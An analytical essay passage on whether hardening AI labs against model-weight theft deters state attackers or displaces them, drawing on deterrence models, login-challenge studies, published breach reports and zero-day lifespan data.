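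Suppose open models match a new closed model eight months after its release, and a theft takes six months from the same date. The thief then has a two-month advantage. RAND's standard state operation can take a year, by which time the stolen model would be no better than a free one. A state can avoid this problem by preparing its access in advance and waiting for a model worth taking. The short-lived advantage of any one model therefore discourages states from starting a new operation much more than it discourages them from using a reserve they have already prepared.

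Distillation and open models may also depend on each other. Moonshot is one of the firms Anthropic accused of distillation, and if distillation helped its models catch up, blocking it would let the gap grow again. Stolen weights would then be more valuable, so a lab that shuts out distillers should expect attackers to have a somewhat stronger incentive to steal its weights.

### Models without a substitute

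The usual reply is that substitutes exist mainly for models that are not very dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this view in *lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He is not worried about the possible theft of GPT-4 but wants to secure artificial general intelligence, which AI companies describe as a system able to automate all cognitive tasks.

An unreleased model has no customers, so a rival cannot pose as one and train on its outputs. Open models are no substitute if others will take a long time to match the model the lab uses internally. If that model can do much of the work of AI research, whoever steals it can also use it to help build the next one. Harris and Harris argue that a lab loses its entire lead from the first and largest stage of training when a rival takes the weights. The lab may even fall behind, since the rival also has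 its own discoveries and has not spent its budget on training that model.

Harris and Harris point out, however, that a lab with more computing power can get better results from the same weights by running the model for longer or in more copies. A state short of chips would therefore gain less from a stolen research model than the model's abilities suggest, although a few months of its help could still be worth a great deal.

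Premise 1 is thus persuasive for a few models and doubtful for most. It is strongest when a model is far ahead of anything public, useful for research or weapons, and wanted by a state with enough chips to run it. Nevo similarly thinks, according to AI Frontiers, that even a national AI project would need the highest security level only if it were so strategic that top-priority state operations against it had to fail. A state may well stop at the easier attack paths if open competitors will match the model within months.

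### Whether the state has a path for this lab

Brundage's examples of successful state attacks, such as the sabotage of the Natanz enrichment plant and the theft of American security-clearance files, show that capable states sometimes get into well-guarded places. They don't show how often such states fail, because failed operations rarely become famous. The Natanz attackers also did not need to extract terabytes of data.

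Harris and Harris describe a capability that is more relevant to a lab. Intelligence professionals told them that the Chinese authorities pressure people abroad through relatives and assets in China. By their account, the pressure starts with small penalties, such as limits on a relative's healthcare or career, and can increase to confiscation, imprisonment and physical intimidation on American soil. A state that already has this capability does not need to develop it after a lab improves its password security.

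The pressure helps a state against a lab only if it reaches someone with access to the weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most of the work in labs would not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. If a lab removes unnecessary access, the number of useful targets may fall from hundreds of employees to a handful, and the state may be unable to pressure any of them. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a lab that has only improved its login security than for one that has also restricted access.

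A state can also attack indirectly. Harris and Harris note that an attacker who destroys a lab's secure facilities may force the lab to move critical work to less secure ones. Destroying the facilities would itself be an escalation, and few states would risk it for an ordinary model.

The size of a state's cyber programme is poor evidence for premise 2. Harris and Harris cite a description of China's state-backed hacking programme as larger than those of all other major nations combined, but that programme has many purposes, including military intelligence, the surveillance of dissidents and access to foreign infrastructure. RAND thinks such a state can run a handful of top-priority operations each year. A lab faces one of these only if stealing its weights displaces another operation near the top of the state's list, and the state has several labs to choose from.

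People arguing about "top-priority" operations can easily mean different things by the phrase. In the online exchange about the two-year target, the sceptic at first took it to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, comparable to keeping the government in power, while the other side meant one of the three most important cyber operations of the year. The two readings imply very different amounts of effort against one company, though the sceptic still considered the target unreasonable after the correction.

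The known attempts against AI companies provide little evidence about this allocation. Harris and Harris mention a Chinese group that sent targeted phishing emails to OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. These cases show interest in the companies, but not that any service has set aside a zero-day or an agent for them, and a service that had done so would try to keep it secret.

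### What the public silence shows

By late 2026 there still appeared to be no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, though the industry remained exposed. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to other businesses. One came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The attackers were criminals rather than a state, and they took datasets and "other AI-related data", which falls short of a confirmed theft of weights.

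Insiders told Harris and Harris, in an investigation that ended in early 2024, that states were "regularly" stealing leading models' weights. The sources are anonymous, and the claim includes no model, date or thief that anyone could check. It may be true, since employees sometimes learn of incidents that a company keeps quiet. Brundage notes that a breach may not hurt a lab's finances or reputation if the public never finds out. But because the claim can't be verified and appears in a report that argues for urgent action, it can support only a modest conclusion.

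The lack of confirmed cases has three possible explanations. States may not have seriously tried, perhaps because substitutes were good enough or because they were waiting for a more valuable model. They may have tried and failed. Or they may have succeeded, and the lab either did not notice or did not tell anyone.

The silence does little to distinguish between the three histories, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the three are equally likely at first. If no state has tried, silence is certain. If the defences worked, it is 90 per cent likely, because a lab might announce that it had stopped an attack. If a theft succeeded, it is 80 per cent likely, because the news might have leaked. Taking the silence into account changes the probabilities from a third each to 37, 33 and 30 per cent.

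A security official at one lab apparently drew a much stronger conclusion. The Washington Times (2024) reported, citing Edouard Harris, that the official was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The story reached Harris through an insider and an AI worker, so the details may be wrong. A look-alike model would be a sign of theft, and its absence is some evidence that no Chinese company had stolen the weights and released them. But an intelligence service has little reason to publish a model it stole. It could use the model itself or quietly let its country's labs learn from it.

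This also explains why the public knows about the leaked Meta and Mistral models. The weights were circulating in public, so nobody needed to detect an intruder.

The three histories bear on different parts of the argument. If no state has made a serious attempt, premise 1 may be false for the models built so far. It could still become true. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, takes what it needs and then sabotages the lab. If states tried and failed, premise 2 or premise 4 is doubtful, at least for the labs they attacked.

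An undetected theft would not settle premise 2, though it would seem to vindicate the sceptics. The thief might have used a flaw like the two that the former OpenAI researcher described. If so, the theft would show what happens when a lab leaves cheap attack paths open, but not whether the same state had another way in once the lab had closed them.

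## Which attackers give up and which change method or target

An attacker whose usual path into a lab has closed can give up, keep trying, or switch to another method or target. Deterrence by denial makes the attacker give up by convincing it that success is too unlikely or would take too many resources, without threatening punishment. In the formula for the gain from hardening, this lowers *q*, the chance that the attacker carries on. A defence that stops an attacker who carries on lowers *s*, the chance of success. The lab keeps its weights either way, but an attacker who is still trying may later find a better method.

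Displacement is a change of method, target or timing that an attacker makes because a defence blocked its first choice. An attacker that changes method still wants the same lab's weights but takes another path, and this is escalation if the new path requires more resources. An attacker that changes target goes after a different victim, and one that changes timing waits, perhaps until the lab neglects an update or trains a better model. A group that attacks a lab's supplier without ever having met resistance at the lab has not been displaced, because it chose the path it preferred.

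When hardening makes an attacker change targets, it can protect one lab without helping anyone else. Suppose a state wants any leading model, and two labs have equally good ones. If one lab hardens and the state steals from the other, the first lab is protected, but the state still gets a model. The state is less likely to switch when one model is far ahead, because no other lab has anything comparable. The lab with the weights most worth stealing can therefore rely least on attackers choosing another target.

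Defences can also protect targets they weren't meant to cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For instance, burglars may avoid a whole street because they don't know which houses have alarms. Similarly, a lab that gives stronger login protection only to the staff who handle model weights might deter attacks on other staff too, if attackers can't tell who has it.

### The price of deterrence

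How strong a defence has to be before an attacker gives up depends on how much the attacker wants the prize. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, work this out by adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment. In their model, an attacker makes *n* attempts. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *a*, independently of the others. If at least one succeeds, the attacker wins a prize worth *G*, so

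expected profit = *G* × [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] − *c* × *n*.

Each attempt is worth less than the one before, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. An attacker for whom the first attempt doesn't pay therefore makes none. If the attacker can vary its effort in tiny steps, even the first step stops paying once the chance per attempt falls to

*a* = 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*).

For a large prize, this threshold is almost exactly *c*/*G*, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of the prize. In the earlier invented example, the criminal values the weights at $2 million, the contractor at $15 million and the state at $1 billion. If each attempt costs $1 million, the criminal stops once the chance of success per attempt falls below 39 per cent, the contractor below 6.5 per cent and the state below 0.1 per cent.

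Ebel and Mitra call the defender's cost of getting down to this threshold the "price of deterrence". How fast it rises with the prize depends on how much each extra unit of defence reduces the attacker's chance of success. They model this reduction with two formulas from an earlier model by Gordon and Loeb. The table applies them to a lab where each attempt starts with a 75 per cent chance of success. In the slow case, the defender has to roughly double its total effort to halve the attacker's chance. In the fast case, each unit of effort removes a quarter of the remaining chance.

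| Prize divided by cost of an attempt | Attacker stops below | Defender's effort, slow case | Defender's effort, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 74 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 749 | 23 |

If the prize grows a hundredfold, the cost of deterrence rises more than a hundredfold in the slow case but only about threefold in the fast one. Anyone who thinks no reasonable budget could deter a state is in effect assuming something like the slow case. Some of the stronger measures may be closer to the fast case. For example, if several people have to approve any transfer of weights, each additional approver could remove a similar share of the remaining risk, provided the approvers are independent.

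In the model, better defence can also provoke more attacks. With a prize worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker's best number of attempts is about 1.9 when each has a 75 per cent chance of success. It rises to 3.7 when the chance is 24 per cent, because the attacker now needs several tries, and drops to zero at 9.5 per cent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls throughout, from 93 per cent to 63 per cent and then to zero. A lab that counts more attacks after hardening may therefore be safer than before.

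Some of the model's assumptions fit a state badly. If the prize is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the model's attacker makes 230 independent attempts and gets in 90 per cent of the time. No intelligence service is likely to have 230 unrelated ways into one company. If the state can manage five attempts, its chance of success is about 5 per cent. The state will probably fail, even though it still wants the weights and the lab has come nowhere near making attacks expensive enough to deter it.

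Ebel and Mitra also assume that the attacker is rational and indifferent to risk, and that the defender understands how the attacker decides. An agency that fears a scandal would stop earlier than they predict, and one whose leaders want a lab's AI model regardless of the consequences might never stop. For a lab, the most important simplification is that every attempt has the same probability of success. The attacker can try harder or stop, but can't switch to another path. In practice, reducing phishing's success rate to far below the threshold won't deter attackers if an unguarded supplier account still works four times in ten.

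A small change in how vulnerable the system is at the start can also shift the defender's best choice between funding full deterrence, buying some protection and spending nothing. Full deterrence is best when the defender's potential loss is large enough compared with the attacker's potential gain, after adjusting for the costs of defence and attack. A lab that counts only its own losses may underestimate the potential loss, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people.

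### Attackers at Google's login page

The best measurements of attackers who give up or fail come from ordinary email accounts. When a login looks suspicious, Google issues a "challenge", a request for further proof of identity such as a code from a text message, approval on a phone, or the answer to a question about the account. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how hijackers who already had account credentials fared against these challenges in early 2018. It covered 300,000 challenges to automated programs (bots), 50,867 to phishers who stole passwords in bulk, and 453 to attackers who targeted particular people.

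The table shows the share of challenges that each type of attacker did not pass.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of last login | 100% | 10% | too few cases |
| Known phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | both of two attacks failed |

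Questions about the account stopped bots but few phishers, who can ask the victim for the answer on the same fake page that collects the password. Codes and prompts stopped nearly all phishers and most targeted attackers. The attackers rank as RAND's scale would suggest. Text-message codes let through 4 per cent of phishing attempts and 24 per cent of targeted ones.

Doerfler and colleagues counted an attacker as stopped if the attacker gave a wrong answer, walked away, or asked for a different challenge. They recorded requests for a different challenge separately, which comes close to measuring displacement directly. Bots made almost no such requests, but phishers and targeted attackers often looked for an easier way in when they met a hard challenge. Phishers asked for a different challenge in 45 per cent of phone prompts and 38 per cent of text-message challenges; for targeted attackers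 the figures were 43 and 12 per cent. The results slightly overstate how well the challenges stopped bots, since some bots only check whether a password is valid and were never meant to go further.

Attackers seldom found a weaker login challenge to switch to, because Google designed its system to pick the strongest challenge that the account's owner should be able to answer, and not to offer a weaker type after a failure. A defender can therefore limit how often attackers switch methods by closing the alternatives at the same time as the main path, at least where it controls all of them, as Google does on its own login page.

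Targeted attackers were also persistent. Some faced as many as 12 challenges before giving up on an account, and others faced as many as nine before getting in. If an attacker has a 24 per cent chance of passing each text-message challenge and the tries are independent, it has a better than even chance of passing at least one in three tries. In *New research*, Google's summary of the work, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) describe criminal groups that offer to break into a single account for about $750 and keep trying for a month or more. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces attackers of this kind.

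Physical security keys did best, but the sample contained only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys, and the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points. Thomas and Moscicki add that no user who relied exclusively on keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation. The way keys work also supports the result. A key responds only to the genuine website, so even a completely fooled victim can't give the attacker a usable login.

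The study measures only how well one path was closed. If a hijacker failed at the login page and then took over the victim's laptop, Google would still have recorded a successful defence. The attackers were also cheap, at $750 per hijacked account, whereas RAND's standard state operation can spend more than 13,000 times that. The figures are therefore good evidence that basic hardening defeats RAND's lower classes of attacker and closes the phishing path to nearly everyone. They don't show what an attacker with other paths does next.

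### One phishing campaign at Twilio and Cloudflare

In July 2022, the same attackers texted employees of two American technology companies links to imitations of each company's login page. At Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, some employees typed in their credentials, and the attackers used these credentials to enter internal systems. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers affected the accounts of 209 of its more than 270,000 customers and 93 users of its login-code app.

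Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects websites, blocked a phishing attack on its employees. At least 76 of them received a message within a minute, and three entered their passwords on a fake page (Cloudflare, 2022). The page was also designed to collect the one-time codes that many companies use as a second check and pass them on before they expired. Cloudflare's employees used physical security keys instead, so the attackers failed when they tried to log in with the correct passwords.

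Cloudflare differed from Twilio in other ways, such as blocking the fake site on company devices within minutes, so comparing the two companies can't isolate the effect of the keys. But the failed logins with correct passwords are good evidence that the keys protected those three accounts. Twilio apparently drew the same conclusion, since it later gave keys to all its employees.

The attackers' next move depended on whether they had succeeded. Cloudflare had seen no further wave by 9 August, 20 days after the attack. Twilio believes the same group had deceived one of its employees over the phone in June. Twilio removed the intruders within 12 hours, but they returned a few weeks later, this time using text messages. When phone carriers and hosting companies shut down the accounts used in the campaign, the group opened new ones elsewhere and continued.

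The campaign was criminal, so a lab can learn only a limited amount from it about states. The group was attacking many targets at once, including technology companies, telecommunications providers and people connected with cryptocurrency, so it lost very little by dropping Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *q* may have been low simply because there were so many other victims. An intelligence service with orders to get one lab's weights has no other targets to move on to. A physical key would defeat its fake login page just as it defeated the criminals', but the service would have much more reason to try another method.

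### A suspected state attacker at the same company

The following year, an attacker of the more worrying kind broke into Cloudflare. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes the November intrusion, which the company attributes to a state. The attacker had obtained credentials through a breach at Okta, the login provider, a month earlier. Cloudflare had meant to replace all the affected credentials but missed one access token and three accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused.

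The attacker used these to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and some of its source code. It opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages, many about remote access and network management. It also gathered 76 of nearly 12,000 source code repositories, and Cloudflare treated those 76 as stolen. Cloudflare believed the attacker wanted lasting access to its global network. The attacker failed to get that access, and Cloudflare removed it from its systems ten days after the first probing.

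Prince and colleagues say the security keys, firewalls and access controls stopped the attacker from spreading. If they are right, this is a diffusion of benefits, because keys meant to defend against phishing also hampered an intruder who had not phished anyone at Cloudflare. Cloudflare sells security products of the kind it praises here, but an outside firm, CrowdStrike, investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

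The case gives little support to the argument that states escalate to their reserves. The attacker got in through an easy path that Cloudflare had meant to close. It also tried the company's login system and a data centre in São Paulo, without success, and the account mentions no zero-day or recruited employee. The attacker may have had nothing better, may have had something better but thought Cloudflare was not worth using it on, or may have run out of time. The case does show that a company can have excellent login protection and still forget four credentials, so even when a state breaches a "hardened" organisation, more thorough hardening might have stopped it.

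### Displacement in crime and terrorism

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer than computer security researchers have. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved or the benefits had spread. Crime had moved in 26 per cent of them, and the benefits had spread in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved nearby, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

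The 26 per cent is a share of observations, not offenders, so it does not show what proportion of offenders went elsewhere or stopped offending. Evaluators can also miss displacement by looking in the wrong place. If they check only the neighbouring streets for burglaries, they will not find a burglar who has switched to fraud. Still, so many evaluations would probably not have found a net benefit if displacement were always complete.

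These results apply reasonably well to opportunistic attackers of companies, because much hacking, like much ordinary crime, depends on a convenient opportunity. They apply poorly to intelligence services, whose officers are paid to complete an assignment and don't lose interest because the first attempt was inconvenient. Diffusion of benefits should also be weaker against a state, because it depends partly on attackers not knowing how far a defence extends, and a state can spend months finding out.

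Terrorist groups are a closer comparison, because they plan, have political aims and accept heavy losses. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. To check whether a policy that reduced one type of attack was followed by more of another, they used vector autoregression, a statistical method that estimates how several series of numbers affect one another over time. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and some attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased.

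Metal detectors protected airlines because terrorists who wanted hostages or publicity could get them elsewhere, so they did not need to get guns past the detectors. Similarly, a state that wants a capable model and can choose between labs can target a different lab, but a state that needs a particular lab's model will have to look for another path into that lab.

Enders and Sandler's findings on embassies fit this second situation better. Fortifying embassies reduced building seizures and hostage-taking, but assassinations rose in the long run. Attackers could still reach diplomats elsewhere. A lab that fortifies its network might similarly find that a state targets its employees instead. The comparison is limited because killing a diplomat in the street serves a terrorist's purpose, while an employee approached outside the office is useful to a thief only if they can access the weights.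 A lab can reduce the number of employees with that access much more easily than a foreign ministry can keep its diplomats indoors.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Many casually motivated offenders give up, while organised groups with strong motives tend to change method or target. Neither study included attackers who wanted one specific object and had a government's resources.

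### How Russian hackers got around a login check

In early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers targeted an organisation in Washington, D.C., for its information about projects in Ukraine. The security firm Volexity investigated the operation and attributed it to a Russian military intelligence group, usually known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. It named the method the "Nearest Neighbor Attack".

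According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024), the hackers guessed the passwords of three employees at the target organisation. The passwords did not get them into its public services, which used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The office Wi-Fi required only a password, but the hackers were thousands of miles out of range. They broke into organisations in nearby buildings, found a computer there with both a wired connection and Wi-Fi, and used it to join the target's network. One of the neighbours had left its own remote-access service without multi-factor authentication.

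The hackers also came back after the first clean-up. They were quiet for a month, and Volexity believed the measures were working, but then they got in through the guest Wi-Fi. That network was supposed to be separate from the internal one, but one computer was connected to both, and one of the stolen accounts still had its old password. heise online's *US company attacked via neighboring third-party WLAN devices* mentions only the guest network as the way in, while TechTarget, quoting Volexity's report, describes two separate entries.

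This is displacement of method, and probably about as clear a case as the public record will offer. After a defence stopped them from using working passwords, the same attackers took another path to the same victim. The month with no visible activity could also be displacement in time, or they may have needed it to find the guest network.

The operation also involved a zero-day. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists it as a flaw in the part of Windows that handles printing. The hackers used it to gain greater control over computers they had already entered, not to replace the blocked login. Microsoft's *Analyzing Forest Blizzard's custom post-compromise tool for exploiting CVE-2022-38028 to obtain credentials* (2024) traces the group's tool for this flaw back to at least June 2020, some 20 months before the operation in Washington,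 and possibly to April 2019. The group was already using the flaw regularly against governments, schools and transport organisations, so it was not a reserve that multi-factor authentication forced a state to reveal.

The route through the neighbours does not look much like a reserve either, since it was not ready beforehand. The hackers had to find and connect guessed passwords, a neighbour's poorly protected remote access and a Wi-Fi network that required only a password. Volexity emphasises that the attack worked only because the Wi-Fi lacked multi-factor authentication. The route is best described as a chain of cheap paths that had been left open, joined in an unexpected way. There is some doubt about this, because the group may have used the trick earlier without getting caught, and knowing how to do it is a kind of capability.

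If the hackers did have a reserve for this situation, it was probably an on-site team. Russian intelligence has used such teams before, including one that officials caught near a Wi-Fi network in The Hague in 2018, according to TechSpot. Volexity, quoted in SecurityWeek, said the new method amounted to close access without the risk of anyone identifying or detaining the operators. So when the direct route was blocked, this state found a less risky substitute for the on-site team it may have had available.

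The case still supports much of the argument made by sceptics of hardening. The hackers carried on and twice reached the data they wanted, so both *q* and *s* were evidently high. Putting multi-factor authentication only on the public services seems to have delayed them and done little else. But the sceptics' second premise is about a state that can get into an organisation after it has closed its cheap paths, and this organisation had closed only some. Nobody outside Russia can say whether the hackers would have sent a team to Washington if the Wi-Fi had been as well protected as the public services.

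The operation shows that a state can respond to hardening in this way, but not how often states do, because state hackers' failures rarely become public.

The data also differed from model weights in size. A neighbour's Wi-Fi is good enough for stealing documents, but a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, and each terabyte would take more than 22 hours to transfer at a sustained 100 megabits per second. An attacker who gets into a lab through such a network would still need a much better way of getting the weights out.

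### Breaches at AI labs' suppliers

A lab that protects its own systems well might expect attackers to turn to its suppliers. One of OpenAI's suppliers, Mixpanel, had a confirmed breach in November 2025. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse how customers navigated the website for its developer service. Mixpanel discovered a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. The intruder exported a dataset, which Mixpanel shared with OpenAI on 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

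The data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. They contained no passwords, access keys or conversations with OpenAI's models, and the intruder did not enter OpenAI's systems. As the company warned, someone could use the information to write convincing phishing emails to its customers, but this would do little to help an attacker steal model weights. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for all its suppliers.

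Neither company's statement provides evidence that the attackers wanted OpenAI's data, found the company too well protected and went to Mixpanel instead, though this is possible. The statements do not name the attacker or describe an earlier attempt on OpenAI. Other Mixpanel customers were also affected, so the attackers may have had no special interest in OpenAI. They may also have gone to Mixpanel first because suppliers are often easier to attack, in which case OpenAI's defences did not make them change target.

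The break-ins at Fireworks AI are also not clear evidence of displacement. One came through a cloud provider, but to count it as displacement, an investigator would have to know that the same criminals had tried a more direct path and been blocked, or at least that they chose the provider because of Fireworks' defences.

Enders and Sandler could detect substitution because airports introduced metal detectors at a known time and they had years of figures from before and after. An equivalent study of AI labs would need the dates when each lab closed particular paths, and records of failed and successful attacks on the labs and their suppliers. Some labs may have part of this in their logs. An outsider who sees only the breaches companies announce can't tell whether an attacker switched to a supplier because a lab closed a path or targeted the supplier from the start.

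## What a state gives up when it spends a reserve

The third premise of the escalation argument is that a state loses less by using up an attack path than it gains from the weights. A state that already holds a zero-day has paid for it, so using it up means losing the chance to use it against someone else. If the loss were only the purchase price, the premise would look easy to satisfy, because the highest published prices for zero-days are a few million dollars and a state may value a leading model's weights at far more.

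### The price of a capability and its future uses

Suppose an intelligence service has paid $2 million for a zero-day in a program that a lab and several foreign ministries use. If the service attacks the lab, and the lab notices and tells the program's maker, a patch will soon block the service's access to the ministries too. If the service values that access at $50 million, the attack could cost it that much. If the ministries have meanwhile switched to another program, the attack costs it almost nothing. The $2 million is already spent, so it doesn't affect the loss in either case.

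The cost of replacing a capability limits what a state loses by using it. If an intelligence service can buy an equally good zero-day for $3 million, it loses $3 million and perhaps some weeks of access to its targets, however valuable those targets are. The loss is therefore largest for capabilities that money can't quickly replace.

Defenders who discover an attack can also learn how the service behind it works. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses how the American government decides whether to report flaws to software makers, mentions two losses from disclosure: the labour that went into the exploit and the operational secrets revealed along with the flaw. A service that loses a zero-day in an attack may suffer both, and a new zero-day makes up only for the lost labour.

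### A model of when to use a capability

A state that waits keeps its capability for a more important occasion, but someone may find and fix the flaw in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, express this trade-off with five quantities:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the state would gain by using the capability now. It knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely the various levels are.
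- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the capability still works next year if the state doesn't use it.
- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it still works next year if the state does use it.
- The discount factor, *w*, is the weight of a gain that comes a year later. At 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today.
- The value, *V*, is what the capability is worth to its owner, counting all the uses it can expect to make of it.

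A state that uses the capability now gains *s* and may still have the capability next year, which together are worth *s* + *wSV*. A state that waits has *wPV*. Using it now is the better choice when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is what the state gives up by using its reserve. In these terms, premise 3 is the claim that the stakes at the lab exceed that loss.

The value *V* depends on how often the state will use the capability:

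*V* = chance of using it × (average stakes when used + *wSV*) + chance of waiting × *wPV*.

Suppose the stakes in any year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.3. If the state acts at stakes of 3 or more, it acts in two years out of three, and the stakes in those years average 4.5. The equation becomes *V* = ⅔ × (4.5 + 0.27*V*) + ⅓ × 0.72*V*, so *V* is about 5.17. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.17, or about 2.33, which confirms that the state should act at 3 or more.

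Better defence can change *S* or *P*. The table shows both changes, and its last two columns give the number of times the state can expect to use the capability before it stops working.

| | *V* | Threshold | State acts at stakes of | Expected uses | Expected uses at stakes of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.3 | 5.17 | 2.33 | 3 or more | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Better detection: *S* = 0.1 | 4.29 | 2.70 | 3 or more | 1.00 | 0.25 |
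| Faster bug-finding: *P* = 0.5 | 4.79 | 0.86 | 1 or more | 1.43 | 0.24 |

Better detection makes the state hold back, so a prize worth 2.5, which would have justified an attack before, no longer does. If stakes are limited to whole numbers, the state happens to attack for the same prizes as before, and the number of attacks drops only because the state loses its capability sooner after using it.

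Faster bug-finding lowers the threshold instead. A capability with only an even chance of working next year is worth less and there is little point in saving it, so the state uses it at any stakes. Whether this helps a lab depends on how much the state values its weights. If they are worth 6 to the state, the lab is somewhat safer, because the capability has often stopped working before the lab becomes a target. If they are worth only 1 or 2, the lab is now exposed to a capability that the state would previously have saved.

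The example slightly exaggerates this effect. Faster bug-finding should also reduce *S*, because someone may find a flaw independently after the state has used it. If *S* falls in proportion to *P*, to about 0.19, the threshold is about 1.2 and the state acts at 2 or more.

Stakes that rise in equal steps also leave out rare, very large prizes. Axelrod and Iliev suggest an alternative with six levels of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the original *P* and *S*, the state waits for stakes of 16 or 32. If *P* falls to 0.5, it acts at 4 or more. A state that expects an occasional huge prize therefore has good reason to keep its best capabilities unused for years, and a lab that judges its safety by the attacks it sees in ordinary years will be too optimistic.

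### How well the model fits real decisions

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. They think Stuxnet had low persistence because it depended on several zero-days at once, and that this and the high stakes favoured early use. They explain Iran's hasty and easily noticed attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by its need to show quickly that it was not passive. Everyday Chinese espionage against companies suggests a low threshold for use, perhaps because the hackers expected their methods to go out of date soon or many victims not to notice.

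The fourth case is economic. In 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, which are needed for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early, because it could have kept the threat for years and used it in a more serious dispute.

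These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it. Outsiders have to guess the stakes and the odds partly from what the state did, and the model can explain a low threshold by either low persistence or high stealth, so many outcomes are consistent with it. If the verdict on rare earths is right, governments also sometimes spend a valuable reserve for a modest gain. A lab shouldn't count on a state to be as patient as would be optimal in the model.

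The model also calculates the value of only one capability at a time. A state with many interchangeable zero-days can spend one and lose only its least important use for them, so premise 3 is easy to satisfy, at least until the stock runs low.

### How long zero-days last

The best public data on *P* come from a private group of exploit developers that gave RAND access to its records. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. For the 127 with usable dates, they measured the time between the group finding a flaw and someone else disclosing it publicly. The average was 6.9 years and the median 5.07. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the stock.

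Other estimates are lower. Flaws the same group bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average. In later work for the US Marine Corps, RAND put the average lifespan of flaws in companies' IT infrastructure at 1,115 days, longer than for most other kinds of software. Brown, whose firm Exodus sells exploits, told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average shelf life was closer to one year, and three years at most.

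If the risk of discovery is the same every year, an average life of *L* years means that *P* = e^(−1/*L*).

| Estimate | Average life | Implied *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery of 5.7 per cent a year | – | 0.94 |
| Flaws the group found itself | 6.9 years | 0.87 |
| Flaws in companies' IT infrastructure | 3.1 years | 0.72 |
| Flaws the group bought | 1.4 years | 0.49 |
| Brown's estimate | 1 year | 0.37 |

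With the stakes from the earlier example, a state should save a flaw it found itself for stakes of 3 or more, but use a bought one whenever it helps at all. This may be because more people know about a bought flaw. The seller knows it, and may have told others or found it by a method that others use too.

The higher figures probably overstate how long a reserve works against a careful lab. Ablon and Bogart describe flaws that nobody ever disclosed but disappeared from newer versions when programmers rewrote the code. Attackers can still exploit these flaws on old installations. A lab that installs new versions promptly therefore removes some of these flaws without knowing they existed, so basic hardening helps a little against zero-days.

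For *S*, Axelrod and Iliev cite an earlier finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. By the same formula, the yearly chance of survival is about 0.31, close to the 0.3 in the example. The average can include only attacks that someone eventually noticed, so the true figure across all targets may be higher, though it should be lower against a lab that watches its systems closely.

### What a replacement costs

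A state that loses a zero-day can often get another one fairly soon. The developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw, and only one in ten exploits took longer than 90 days. These figures exclude the time spent finding the flaw. Ablon and Bogart conclude that scarcity accounts for most of an exploit's price, and labour for much less. They think any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

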